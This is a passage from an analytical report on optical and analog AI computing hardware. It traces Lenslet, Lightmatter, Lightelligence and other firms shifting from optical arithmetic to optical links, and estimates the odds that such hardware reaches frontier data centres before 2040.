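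The Israeli company Lenslet tried to sell an optical processor as early as 2003. *Optical DSP makes commercial debut* (Hewett, 2003) describes its core as an array of 256 small lasers, a spatial light modulator, lenses and detectors. The core multiplied a vector of 256 eight-bit numbers by a 256 × 256 matrix every 8 nanoseconds. Two digital processors handled the rest of the work, according to Lenslet's data sheet, *EnLight256*.

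Those specifications are close to recent ones. The EnLight256 held 65,536 weights, the same number as the four cores of Lightmatter's 2025 processor. At 8 nanoseconds per step, it would have performed about 16 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the speed of Lightmatter's processor, which came 22 years later. Lenslet advertised it as 1,000 times faster than the best digital signal processors of the time and offered a demonstrator to developers of military, multimedia and communications equipment.

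Lenslet raised $27 million in its first two years and nothing after 2000. It began cutting back in 2003, the year of the launch, and laid off its last 30 employees in early 2006. Globes' *Optical processing co Lenslet closes* (2006) reports that it never developed a complete product.

### The case against optical logic

Lenslet's processor was analog, but for decades much of the research on optical computing aimed at digital logic, using light to switch light as transistors switch currents. At Bell Labs, David Miller and his colleagues built working digital systems with tens of thousands of light beams. According to Stanford University's summary of Miller's career (*DM Career Summary*, 2024), this work exposed the limits of optical logic and raised interest in optical links.

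Miller (2010), in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, lists what an optical logic gate would have to do:

- Its output must have the right form to serve as the next gate's input, and must be strong enough to drive at least two gates.
- It must clean up the signal, so that errors don't build up from gate to gate.
- Light reflected back into its output must not act as an input.
- It must work without extremely precise adjustment.
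- It must recognise a 1 even if the beam has lost light on the way.

Transistors meet all of these criteria. Miller knew of only one optical device that had met them well enough for large systems. An optical gate would also have to match the energy use of a transistor, which was already around a femtojoule per operation. He expected future transistors to need only tens of attojoules, the energy of a few hundred photons.

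*To the Editor*, a letter to *Nature Photonics* from the same year, identifies cost as an obstacle in addition to the lack of a good optical memory. Electronic chips are cheap largely because their transistors measure tens of nanometres. Optical devices are larger, measuring micrometres.

The companies founded since 2017 avoid some of these objections. As McMahon explains, they build special-purpose analog machines for tasks that tolerate errors, so they don't need an optical transistor. The objections about memory, size and energy still apply.

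### Lightmatter's processor and its dates

Nicholas Harris, Darius Bunandar and Thomas Graham founded Lightmatter in 2017. Harris had come to MIT to work on quantum computing with light. According to MIT News' *Startup accelerates progress toward light-speed computing*, he noticed the crowds at lectures on deep learning and realised that his chips could do the arithmetic for deep learning.

In August 2020 Lightmatter presented a test chip at the Hot Chips processor conference. VentureBeat's *Photonics startup Lightmatter details P1, its AI optical accelerator chip* gave autumn 2021 as the release date and noted that the company claimed to beat Nvidia's GPUs but had not published benchmarks. Lightmatter now dates its Envise processor to this presentation, but its May 2021 press release lists Envise as the company's latest announcement, after a photonic computer called Mars.

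Lightmatter planned to start shipping servers with 16 Envise chips later in 2021, according to AI Business' *Claims it can beat Nvidia in major deep learning workloads*. It promised that the servers would run some inference tasks up to ten times as fast as servers with Nvidia's A100, with seven times the energy efficiency. Lightmatter raised $80 million in May 2021, and a headline about the funding said it was bringing its "photonic compute chip to market".

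Two years later Envise was still not on sale. Lee's *AI boom triples valuation of Lightmatter, US startup using light for computing* reported in 2023 that customers would test it that year. In March 2024 MIT News still presented Envise as one of the company's first two products. But when Lightmatter published detailed results for a photonic processor in April 2025, it introduced them as research and "a look-ahead". In the same announcement, Lightmatter wrote that today's problem was connecting millions of chips and that it was "fully committed to addressing that challenge for our customers".

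The published results help explain the change. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 400 watts, or about 0.8 TOPS/W. Lightmatter's processor also reaches about 0.8 TOPS/W. On these peak figures, it shows none of the sevenfold advantage over a 2020 GPU, and Nvidia has since released much more efficient chips.

### How the links took over

Lightmatter had worked on optical links from early on. Its 2020 presentation included a wafer-sized optical platform that would let about 50 of its processors exchange data. In 2021 this idea became a product called Passage, which at first supported the company's computing business. According to TechInsights' *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically*, Lightmatter's computing work had shown that connections between processors were limiting further gains.

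Harris told Lee in 2023 that the boom in generative AI had brought data-centre orders for Passage. In October 2024, Lightmatter raised $400 million at a valuation of $4.4 billion to prepare Passage for mass deployment.

In 2021, Lightmatter was raising money to bring both products to market, and its announcements featured Envise most prominently. The company's *Building What Comes Next* now describes the sequence as a plan that became clear that year, to solve the connection problem first and then transform computing. The announcements don't support such a tidy account.

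Lightmatter's current product menu lists Passage optical links, a laser called Guide that supplies light for links, and reference platforms that customers can use to evaluate the links, but not the Envise processor. In January 2026 the company was sending samples of Guide to customers, according to insideHPC's *Lightmatter Introduces Guide Light Engine for AI with VLSP Technology*. Its roadmap mentions Envise only under "2030+". Lightmatter still advertises Envise at 262 trillion operations per watt, but gives no basis for the figure, which is more than 300 times the efficiency calculated from the company's own published speed and power.

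Passage has also missed dates. In 2023 Harris expected mass production and use in data centres the following year. Nellis (2025), in *Lightmatter releases new photonics technology for AI chips*, reported that the company would release an interposer, a layer that sits under several chips and connects them, in 2025, and a smaller optical chiplet in 2026. The roadmap now has three stages:

1. In 2026, optical parts near the processor's package enter production systems.
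2. In 2027, the optical parts move into the package.
3. From 2028, an optical interposer connects the chiplets within a package.

In October 2026 Lightmatter showed a network switch tray, built with the manufacturer Flex to validate production, and a prototype tray with four AI accelerators. The accelerators share 102.4 terabits per second of optical bandwidth, according to Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026). That is 3.2 terabytes per second each, or 40% of the B200's memory bandwidth. The links were still moving towards volume production.

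### Lightelligence sells both

Lightelligence added optical links while keeping its computing cards. YesPress' *Lightelligence* (2026), a company profile, dates the company's first link products to 2023, two years after PACE. In *財務資料*, the financial section of its draft listing document, Lightelligence says it turned to links because large-scale optical computing needs the industry to mature further, while links bring in money sooner and build skills and customer relationships that optical computing will need later.

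Optical links made up 79.2% of Lightelligence's 2025 revenue of 106 million yuan (about $16 million), according to Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Everything else, including computing, brought in about 22 million yuan. The company lost 1.34 billion yuan that year and spent 479 million yuan on research, about four and a half times its revenue.

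Lightelligence isn't yet a major supplier of links either. KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* reports that the company has 88.3% of the Chinese market among independent suppliers of scale-up links, which join accelerators into one large machine, but only 1.4% of the market as a whole.

Demand is much greater for optical links than for optical computing. Lightelligence's *業務*, the business section of the same document, cites Frost & Sullivan estimates that put the Chinese market for scale-up optical links at 5.7 billion yuan in 2025, about 90 times the 63.7 million yuan market for optical computing products.

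Investors were still enthusiastic when Lightelligence listed in Hong Kong on 28 April 2026. Its shares made the biggest opening jump of any sizeable listing there since at least 1985, according to China Daily (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that the company had yet to generate meaningful revenue and that investors were betting on its technological lead. Frost & Sullivan expects optical chips to grow from less than 0.5% of China's AI inference market to 20% by 2040. That would require their share to grow by about 30% a year for 14 years, starting from 0.5%, and today's small sales are weak evidence that it will.

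### Others that changed course

In 2020 and 2021, VentureBeat and AI Business named several rivals to Lightmatter, including LightOn, Optalysys and Luminous. All three have since moved away from optical arithmetic for AI, as have Celestial AI and Salience Labs.

| Company | Original product | Change | Date | Reason, stated or apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Envise photonic processor | Sells links and lasers, with Envise postponed to "2030+" | 2021 to 2025 | Connecting chips is the problem to solve today |
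| Lightelligence | PACE photonic processor | Added links, still makes computing cards | From 2023 | Links sell sooner |
| Celestial AI | AI accelerator | Links between processors and memory | By 2023 | Data movement limits AI systems |
| Luminous | Photonic AI chip | Electronic computer with optical links | By 2022 | Communication between chips is the bottleneck |
| Salience Labs | Photonic AI processor | Optical switches for data centres | By 2025 | Networks hold back AI clusters |
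| Optalysys | Optical Fourier transforms | Hardware for computing on encrypted data | By 2023 | The encryption method needs many such transforms |
| LightOn | Optical co-processor | Language-model software | By 2024 | Demand for generative AI |

Celestial AI had the most valuable outcome. Sacra's *Lightmatter's Broader System Approach* reports that it raised $175 million in March 2024 and concentrated on moving data between processors and memory. In December 2025 the chipmaker Marvell announced that it would buy the company for about $3.25 billion, with further payments if sales grew fast enough. Marvell wanted the optical links, so the price doesn't measure the value of optical arithmetic.

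LightOn and Optalysys left optical arithmetic for quite different businesses rather than for links, which suggests that the appeal of links only partly explains why companies left. They also left because optical arithmetic was hard to sell.

### Why links were easier to sell

Light has a physical advantage over wires that it doesn't have over transistors. An electrical signal has to charge the wire, so the energy per bit grows with the wire's length. Miller explains that an optical signal only has to deliver enough energy to charge the detector at the far end.

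Charging a wire with a capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre to 0.8 volts takes 1.3 picojoules (pJ) for one centimetre and 13 pJ for ten. A detector with a capacitance of 0.01 picofarads needs about 50,000 photons, or 0.006 pJ. Distance doesn't change that figure, apart from losses along the way.

Real links use far more energy than this because of their lasers, drivers and receivers. Lightmatter's *llms.txt* (2026), a summary of the company's site, gives 5 pJ per bit for one Passage product. That is 40 pJ per byte, compared with 64 pJ for the electrical link between A100s in the table near the start. The two figures may not cover the same parts, but they suggest the energy saving is moderate. Reach and bandwidth probably matter more to buyers. Lightmatter says copper connections limit tightly linked AI systems to one or two racks.

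Links also avoid the precision problem, because a digital receiver only has to distinguish a 1 from a 0. If a 0 is darkness and a 1 is a pulse from which an ideal detector registers 21 photons on average, the detector misses a 1 with a probability of e⁻²¹, or less than one in a billion. Eight such bits take at most 168 photons. An analog result with 8 effective bits takes about 98,000, because the detector has to measure the light's brightness, not just detect its presence. Practical receivers need much more light in both cases. A link can also detect and correct its errors, whereas an error in an analog sum can't be recognized from the result.

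Communications systems also need far fewer optical devices than a general-purpose optical computer, according to Communications of the ACM, so fewer parts have to work. The Passage product above carries 6.4 terabits per second over lanes of 200 gigabits per second, so it needs only 32 lanes, while Lightmatter's processor needs about a million photonic elements.

Buyers may favor optical links over optical processors mainly because they can keep their GPUs. Links don't change a model's answers, and developers don't have to retrain the model or rewrite its software for new arithmetic. Lightelligence similarly says that links came first because they connect the electronic chips customers already use. Link companies therefore gain when Nvidia sells more GPUs, while optical processor companies have to persuade customers to buy fewer.

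That doesn't guarantee success for any particular start-up. Nellis reports that Nvidia introduced optics in some of its networking chips in March 2025, although its chief executive considered the technology too immature to use in all of them. Companies from other fields are also developing optical networking hardware. PsiQuantum, which is developing a light-based quantum computer, has built an eight-port optical switch for data centres. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) compares it with Google's mirror-based switches, which have 136 ports.

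### What optical computing gains from links

Optical links and optical processors use many of the same parts: lasers, modulators, waveguides, detectors, and packages that hold optical and electronic chips together. Growing sales of links pay for factories that can make these parts. In September 2026 Tower Semiconductor and NewPhotonics announced high-volume shipments of optical link chips with built-in lasers, according to Semiconductor Today's *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs*. A company designing an optical processor can now hire engineers and use production lines that Lenslet didn't have.

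Mass production of optical links helps with cost and reliability more than with the main technical obstacles. A modulator for a link has to switch cleanly between only a few levels, while one for 8-bit multiplication has to produce 256. Mass production also doesn't provide optical memory or make analog-to-digital conversion more efficient. Better links also help competing GPUs, because operators can combine more of them into one machine.

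### Companies still building optical processors

Q.ANT has stayed with photonic computing and is the furthest along in Europe. Its second-generation processor, launched in 2025, multiplies matrices and performs nonlinear functions. The version announced in November 2026 adds optical Fourier transforms. Both fit into standard servers as co-processors, so a customer can add one without replacing its GPUs.

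Photonics Online reports that Q.ANT released an open-source software kit in September 2026, with a simulator for developers who have no optical hardware. It also reports that a pilot with the hosting company IONOS gives users access to real processors. Q.ANT plans to sell commercial systems that combine both versions in the second half of 2027. The announcement names no customer buying in volume, and pilots mainly show that the hardware runs outside the company's laboratory. They will be better evidence once users publish speed and energy measurements on their own tasks.

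In China, Lightelligence can fund further work on PACE 2 with money from its listing and its optical-link business, which gives it more time than Lenslet had. But Frost & Sullivan estimates the whole Chinese market in 2025 at 63.7 million yuan, which would buy only a few hundred high-end GPUs.

Investors are still funding new companies that work on optical arithmetic. Neurophos, an American start-up, raised $110 million in January 2026. It says that its modulators are 10,000 times smaller than conventional ones, and the size of optical components is one of the oldest objections to optical computing. Lightmatter's cores hold about 47 weights per square millimetre. If a whole core could shrink by a factor of 10,000, it would hold about 470,000 per square millimetre, slightly more than the flash chip of 2022. However, the converters and control circuits wouldn't shrink with the modulators. Neurophos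 doesn't expect to deliver its first systems before 2028.

Lumai, a University of Oxford spinout, raised more than $10 million in 2025 for an AI accelerator that sends light through open space instead of waveguides. Its basic arrangement of light sources, lenses, a modulator panel and detectors is similar to that of the device Lenslet put on sale in 2003.

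## What adoption in frontier data centres before 2040 would require

Mythic promises its next analog chip for 2027, Neurophos its first optical systems for 2028 at the earliest, and Lightmatter lists its processor under "2030+". Even if all of them deliver, selling accelerator cards isn't the same as supplying frontier AI. Two tests can tell the difference:

- **Share test:** in at least one year before 2040, the technology performs a tenth or more of the arithmetic in newly installed frontier capacity.
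- **Cost test:** the technology cuts the cost per useful operation to half or less of what digital chips would cost on their current trend.

Optical links and digital in-memory computing don't count towards either test. An operation is useful only if it contributes to an answer as good as a digital chip's, so any extra rounds of calculation count as overhead.

The share test is demanding because the market is so large. According to *AI chips*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A tenth of the computing power from that one product line equals 200,000 H100s. Matching it every quarter would take about 2 million EnCharge EN100 cards at their published 8-bit speed, or 6 million of Lightmatter's processors at their published peak speed. The computing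 power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### The lead a new technology needs

Digital chips improve while a new technology moves from the laboratory to the factory. If digital efficiency grows by a factor g each year, and the new technology takes L years to reach volume, then

lead needed to tie = g^L

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so g is about 1.4. A new chip therefore needs to be about 5.4 times as efficient as today's digital chips if it takes five years to reach volume production, and about 15 times as efficient if it takes eight. Other measures of digital progress give quite different answers.

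| What improves | Growth per year | Lead needed over 5 years | Lead needed over 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per watt, best Nvidia GPU of each year | 55% | 9.1 | 34 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 7.3 | 24 |
| Energy efficiency of AI hardware | 40% | 5.4 | 15 |
| 8-bit operations per watt, H100 to B200 | 26% | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt, best Nvidia GPU of each year | 19% | 2.4 | 4.1 |

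The top and bottom rows come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. The 55% figure probably overstates future growth because it includes gains from two changes that cannot be repeated. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, which together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold.

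The cost test uses the row for performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales and prices. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%, so the lead needed to tie over eight years could be anywhere from 12 to 58 times. Passing the cost test takes twice the lead needed to tie, or about 49 times at the central estimate.

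These calculations assume that the new technology does not improve during the wait. If it improves by a factor h each year, the lead it needs falls to (g/h)^L. For example, if digital chips improve by 40% a year and analog chips by 20%, an eight-year wait requires only a 3.4-fold lead. But a company can improve its chips every year only if someone funds several generations before large sales begin, and Mythic's investors stopped funding it in 2022.

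### When digital progress slows

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient ordinary silicon logic can ever become. They counted the energy to switch transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × ℓ × N × V²

Q is the energy used each time a transistor switches, N the number of transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation, C the capacitance of a wire per unit length, ℓ the average length of a wire and V the supply voltage. For each quantity, the calculation uses a wide range of values that future chips might reach. N, for example, runs from 30 to 3,000 for a 4-bit operation, and V from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4,700 TOPS/W at 4 bits, with a typical uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

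That ceiling is about 207 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for precision, and about 380 times the B300's 4-bit rating. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, digital chips would reach it around 2043, or around 2038 if the true ceiling is five times lower. So the physics of silicon logic probably won't stop digital progress early enough to help a rival technology before 2040.

Manufacturing could slow it much sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes the plans of imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers. Imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to stay at 42 nanometres from about 2030 to 2036, and chipmakers to gain density by stacking transistors from about 2033. Gate spacing multiplied by the height of a standard block of logic, a rough measure of area, falls from 6,336 square nanometres today to 1,950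 in 2038, a gain in density of only about 10% a year. The schedule has also slipped. An earlier imec roadmap, which Bits&Chips reported, put a 0.2-nanometre generation in 2036, while the new one reaches only 0.3 nanometres in 2038.

*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) says that improvements in density, power and chip cost have already "slowed to a crawl". Efficiency has still kept rising because designers have found other savings in number formats, matrix units and packaging. The table starts from the B300's 12.3 TOPS/W in 2025 and shows how much future efficiency depends on whether designers find more of these savings.

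| Growth in digital efficiency | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year throughout | 66 TOPS/W | 254 TOPS/W | 976 TOPS/W |
| 40% until 2032, then 10% | 66 TOPS/W | 157 TOPS/W | 230 TOPS/W |
| 10% a year throughout | 20 TOPS/W | 29 TOPS/W | 42 TOPS/W |

In the middle case, a technology demonstrated in 2030 and sold in volume in 2038 needs a 3.5-fold lead instead of a 15-fold one. A slowdown in silicon progress in the early 2030s would therefore help newcomers more than almost anything they could do themselves. It would help less than these figures suggest, though, because it would also hold back the digital parts of analog and optical machines.

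### How long adoption takes

Past technologies took between two and more than thirty years to get from a first demonstration, or a decision to build, to volume use.

| Technology | Start | Volume use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | Project begins, 2013 | Google's data centres, 2015 | 2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | First chips, 2013 | Nvidia's P100, 2016 | 3 |
| Nanosheet transistors | IBM presents them, 2014 | Current leading-edge chips | More than 10 |
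| Silicon-photonic links | Fast silicon modulator, 2004 | Volume shipments to data centres, 2016 | 12 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | First printed patterns, mid-1980s | Volume chip production, 2019 | More than 30 |

The nanosheet dates come from TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET*. It also dates the proposal for stacked transistors to around 2006, so that idea will have taken about 27 years if imec's schedule holds.

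The TPU was adopted quickly because it was an ordinary digital chip that existing factories could make, and Google was its own customer. High-bandwidth memory stacked familiar DRAM and left software almost unchanged. The first version held only half as much as the best conventional graphics memory, 16 gigabytes against 32 (Del Sozzo et al.), but buyers accepted it because more than doubling the bandwidth mattered more. The slow cases all needed new devices or new factory equipment.

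Analog arrays and optical processors are closer to the slow group. Nine years after the MIT chip of 2017 revived interest in optical computing, no optical processor is in volume use. A complete prototype that runs a large model well could plausibly reach volume use in five years if an existing factory can make the chip and a large company backs it. Eight years is more likely for a start-up that also has to establish a new manufacturing process.

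The final step can be fast. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB200 accounted for about 20% of spending on AI chips in its first quarter of sales, at the end of 2024, and 47% in the next quarter. A technology that Nvidia or Google built into its own accelerator could therefore pass the share test within months of launch, but a start-up selling a separate card would have to win customers one by one.

### Milestones for 2030 and 2034

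To rise from 0.1% of new frontier capacity in 2034 to 10% in 2039, a technology's share would have to grow 2.5-fold every year. If the whole market also keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the technology's output would have to rise more than sixfold a year. Starting from 1% in 2034 would lower the required output growth to fourfold a year. A technology that is still in pilot projects in 2034 will almost certainly be too late, unless a major chipmaker adopts it.

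A complete and convincing machine has to exist by about 2030, eight years before 2038. The table gives reasonable thresholds for each approach.

| Approach | By about 2030 | By about 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Analog arrays | One system holds 100 billion weights and writes long answers as well as a GPU does | A frontier developer serves its own model on the system, and a large factory makes the chips |
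| Optical arithmetic | A card beats that year's GPUs at 4 bits, with lasers, converters and memory included | A major chipmaker puts an optical multiplier in its accelerator's package |
| Physics-based models | A physical chip matches its simulation on a language model with useful quality | A developer trains a model close to the frontier for this hardware |

Measurements by outsiders matter as much as the dates, as Lightmatter's early claims against the A100 showed.

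### What a power shortage is worth

The best commercial argument for new hardware is that operators can't get enough electricity. Once a site reaches its power limit, its operator can sell more AI services from it only by getting more work from each watt. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, says available power increasingly limits AI capacity, and it now ranks systems in its hardware test by how many agents they can serve per megawatt.

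Outside such sites, saving electricity saves little money compared with the price of the chip. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a 700-watt H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, while the chip itself sold for $30,000. A chip with the same price and speed that used no electricity would cut the total by 9%. To pass the cost test, analog and optical chips must also cost much less to buy per unit of computation.

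GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI. If everything else stayed the same, a site that had run out of power could hold 1.7 times as many accelerators if they used no power at all. The true gain would be larger because cooler chips need less cooling, but the processors, memory and network equipment would still need power. Epoch AI has also argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

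Nvidia could respond to a cheaper rival by cutting its prices. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices for its chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A start-up whose only advantage is charging half Nvidia's current prices could therefore lose that advantage. It needs to make each unit of computing power for less than Nvidia and Google do.

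### Demand, factories and software

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Customers who can't buy enough GPUs may accept a chip that is harder to use.

The shortage also affects parts that analog arrays could partly do without. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than the supply of processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. An array that stores its weights needs no HBM for them, and older factories can make flash arrays. Avoiding these shortages may be a better selling point than efficiency, since a buyer with no alternative doesn't need the chip to beat a GPU at everything.

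A frontier model would need hundreds of analog chips, with packaging and links to connect them, and its KV cache would still need fast memory. The materials in a chip also affect where it can be made. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres. A design that uses this foundry's standard processes has to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity, while one that needs phase-change material or lithium niobate has to find or build capacity elsewhere.

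Digital systems also gain from better software and system design. Google said the energy for an AI query fell 33-fold in a single year, far more than chips alone could deliver (Ars Technica, *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x*, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The g in the formula covers only hardware, so the effective target moves faster than g whenever new savings depend on GPU features.

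SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calls serving AI agents a systems problem. Software has to move KV caches between machines, send each conversation to the machine that already holds its cache, and shift older data to cheaper memory. A new accelerator has to work with all of this software. However, AI systems now write most of the leading labs' code, and they can port software to unfamiliar chips far faster than the engineers at Mythic or Rain could. Software will probably be a smaller obstacle in 2034 than it was in 2024, but the obstacles of noise and limited memory capacity won't shrink in the same way.

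The timing also depends on how far precision can fall. If models can't go below 4 bits, digital designers lose a source of progress they have used for a decade, and g falls, while many analog designs still have savings to gain at 4 bits.

### Public money and China's chip controls

Governments can support a technology that private buyers won't. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Scaling Compute, a £42 million programme to find ways of cutting the cost of AI hardware more than 1,000-fold. A public funder can wait longer than Mythic's investors did, but the programme pays for useful prototypes, not factories. Buyers spent about £42 million on Nvidia's GB300 chips every four hours in late 2025.

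China has a stronger motive to adopt optical computing. In June 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence opened a laboratory for photonic computing chips. Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, describes the laboratory as part of a strategy to get around American export controls. Optical components don't need the smallest transistors, so a country can make good ones without access to the latest factories.

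Export controls also reduce the lead a photonic chip would need in China, where buyers would compare it with the chips on sale there rather than the world's best GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the most powerful controlled chips outperform the best uncontrolled ones by a factor of 23.6, and that proposed rule changes would reduce this to 3.54. If the smaller gap also held for efficiency and lasted eight years, a photonic chip sold in China would need to be about 4 times as efficient as today's best GPUs, instead of 15 times.

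In China, photonic processors would compete mainly with the country's own digital chips. Huawei already equips large data centres with its Ascend processors, although Epoch AI estimates that the one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2. Photonic processors also need advanced memory and electronic control chips, so they avoid only some of the restrictions. And China is too small a market to decide the share test alone. It has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it made itself, so photonics would have to supply practically everything China installs to meet the test there.

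### AI systems that design hardware

AI could change these timetables more than any government could. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems design better chips, which run better AI. It estimates that efficiency could rise about 100-fold with the present kind of chip and about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Most of the million-fold gain would require moving beyond conventional silicon logic. Analog and optical computing are two ways to do that, and reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits, is another.

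Automated research is well suited to several of the problems described earlier. Zhu and colleagues consider the lack of software for designing optics and electronics together a major gap in photonics. AI can help write that software, and it can search for better device shapes, calibration methods and ways to train models that tolerate noise. Physics-based models would gain the most, because researchers can develop them in simulation before any chip exists.

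Factories and physical tests are harder to speed up. A new chip takes months to produce, and engineers need time to test whether its cells keep their state in a hot server. IO+'s *When AI outruns the microchip* contrasts the monthly pace of change in AI with the semiconductor industry, where change takes years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing projects adds about a year of lead time.

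Digital chip designers have the same AI tools as analog designers and can use the results sooner. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first chip took nine months to develop. OpenAI said in August that the chip delivers 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per watt of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. At nine months per design, a start-up that needs eight years to bring an analog chip to market could face ten generations of digital competitors.

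Very fast AI-driven research could still favour new hardware eventually. Suppose AI doubles the efficiency of digital chips every year. The efficiency lead that new hardware needs to offset five years of digital progress would then rise from 5.4-fold to 32-fold, which would rule out most current proposals. But digital chips would also reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate of their ceiling around 2034 instead of 2043. After that, further gains would have to come from a different kind of machine, and AI systems far more capable than today's would be looking for one. This makes the late 2030s much less predictable than the trends suggest.

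### What forecasters assume

Most forecasts of computing power leave out non-digital hardware. Ho and colleagues explicitly exclude analog logic, optics and in-memory computing from their ceiling. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, an older forecast, covers only GPUs built from conventional transistors and predicts that their performance will plateau between 2027 and 2035. Imec's roadmap includes optics, but to carry data in and out of the package rather than to compute.

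Technical reviews are cautious too. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that photonic and neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips are not yet production platforms for frontier models, and that photonics will be most useful for links in the near term. Zhu and colleagues are much more optimistic about optical efficiency than Morison and colleagues, but they still consider it unclear when optical computing will give a whole system a lasting advantage. The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* is more favourable and calls optical computing the most promising successor to silicon.

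None of these works gives a probability that non-digital hardware will reach frontier data centres by a certain date. The closest is Frost & Sullivan's forecast that optical chips will take 20% of China's AI inference market by 2040. If China still had a tenth of the world's AI computing power, that would be about 2% of the total, so even this very optimistic forecast would fail the share test.

### Three separate judgements

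The percentages below are rough estimates of the chance that each approach passes at least one of the two tests before 2040. They allow for a slowdown in digital hardware progress and a large contribution from AI researchers, and would be several times lower without these.

Analog arrays have about a 15% chance of being adopted in frontier data centres before 2040. Their best market is generating text with large mixture-of-experts models. IBM's HERMES chip is 32 times as energy-efficient as an A100 serving 64 users, but only about 8 times if the A100 uses 4-bit weights. The A100 dates from 2020, and if memory bandwidth per watt keeps growing by 19% a year, it will have risen about 24-fold by 2038. Analog arrays would then have to be three times as efficient as HERMES to match the GPUs of 2038, and six times to be twice as efficient as those GPUs. A design built on a newer process than HERMES's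 14-nanometre one could plausibly achieve that. Storing hundreds of billions of weights at a competitive price is much harder, and so is keeping long answers accurate. Digital in-memory chips could also take this market first.

Optical arithmetic has about a 5% chance of being adopted in frontier data centres before 2040. To match digital chips in 2038, the best 4-bit design that Morison and colleagues modelled would have to improve about 30-fold if digital progress slows to 10% a year, and about 700-fold if it continues at 40%. They calculate that better components would bring far smaller gains. A more promising route is to combine photonic and electronic in-memory processors in hybrid systems, which *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) describes. Optical arithmetic might then enter data centres as one part of another company's accelerator, built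 on production lines that sales of optical links have paid for.

**Physics-based models** have about a 3% chance of adoption in frontier data centres before 2040. A 1,000-fold saving would still beat digital hardware that improved by 40% a year for twenty years. But no one has shown such a saving on a physical machine, and developers would have to replace the transformer as well as the GPU. The chance isn't zero because AI researchers can already work in software on the hardest part, which is finding a model that works well under a fixed physical equation. If Un-0 or a successor matched leading language models in simulation by 2030, this estimate should rise sharply, even before anyone had built the chip.
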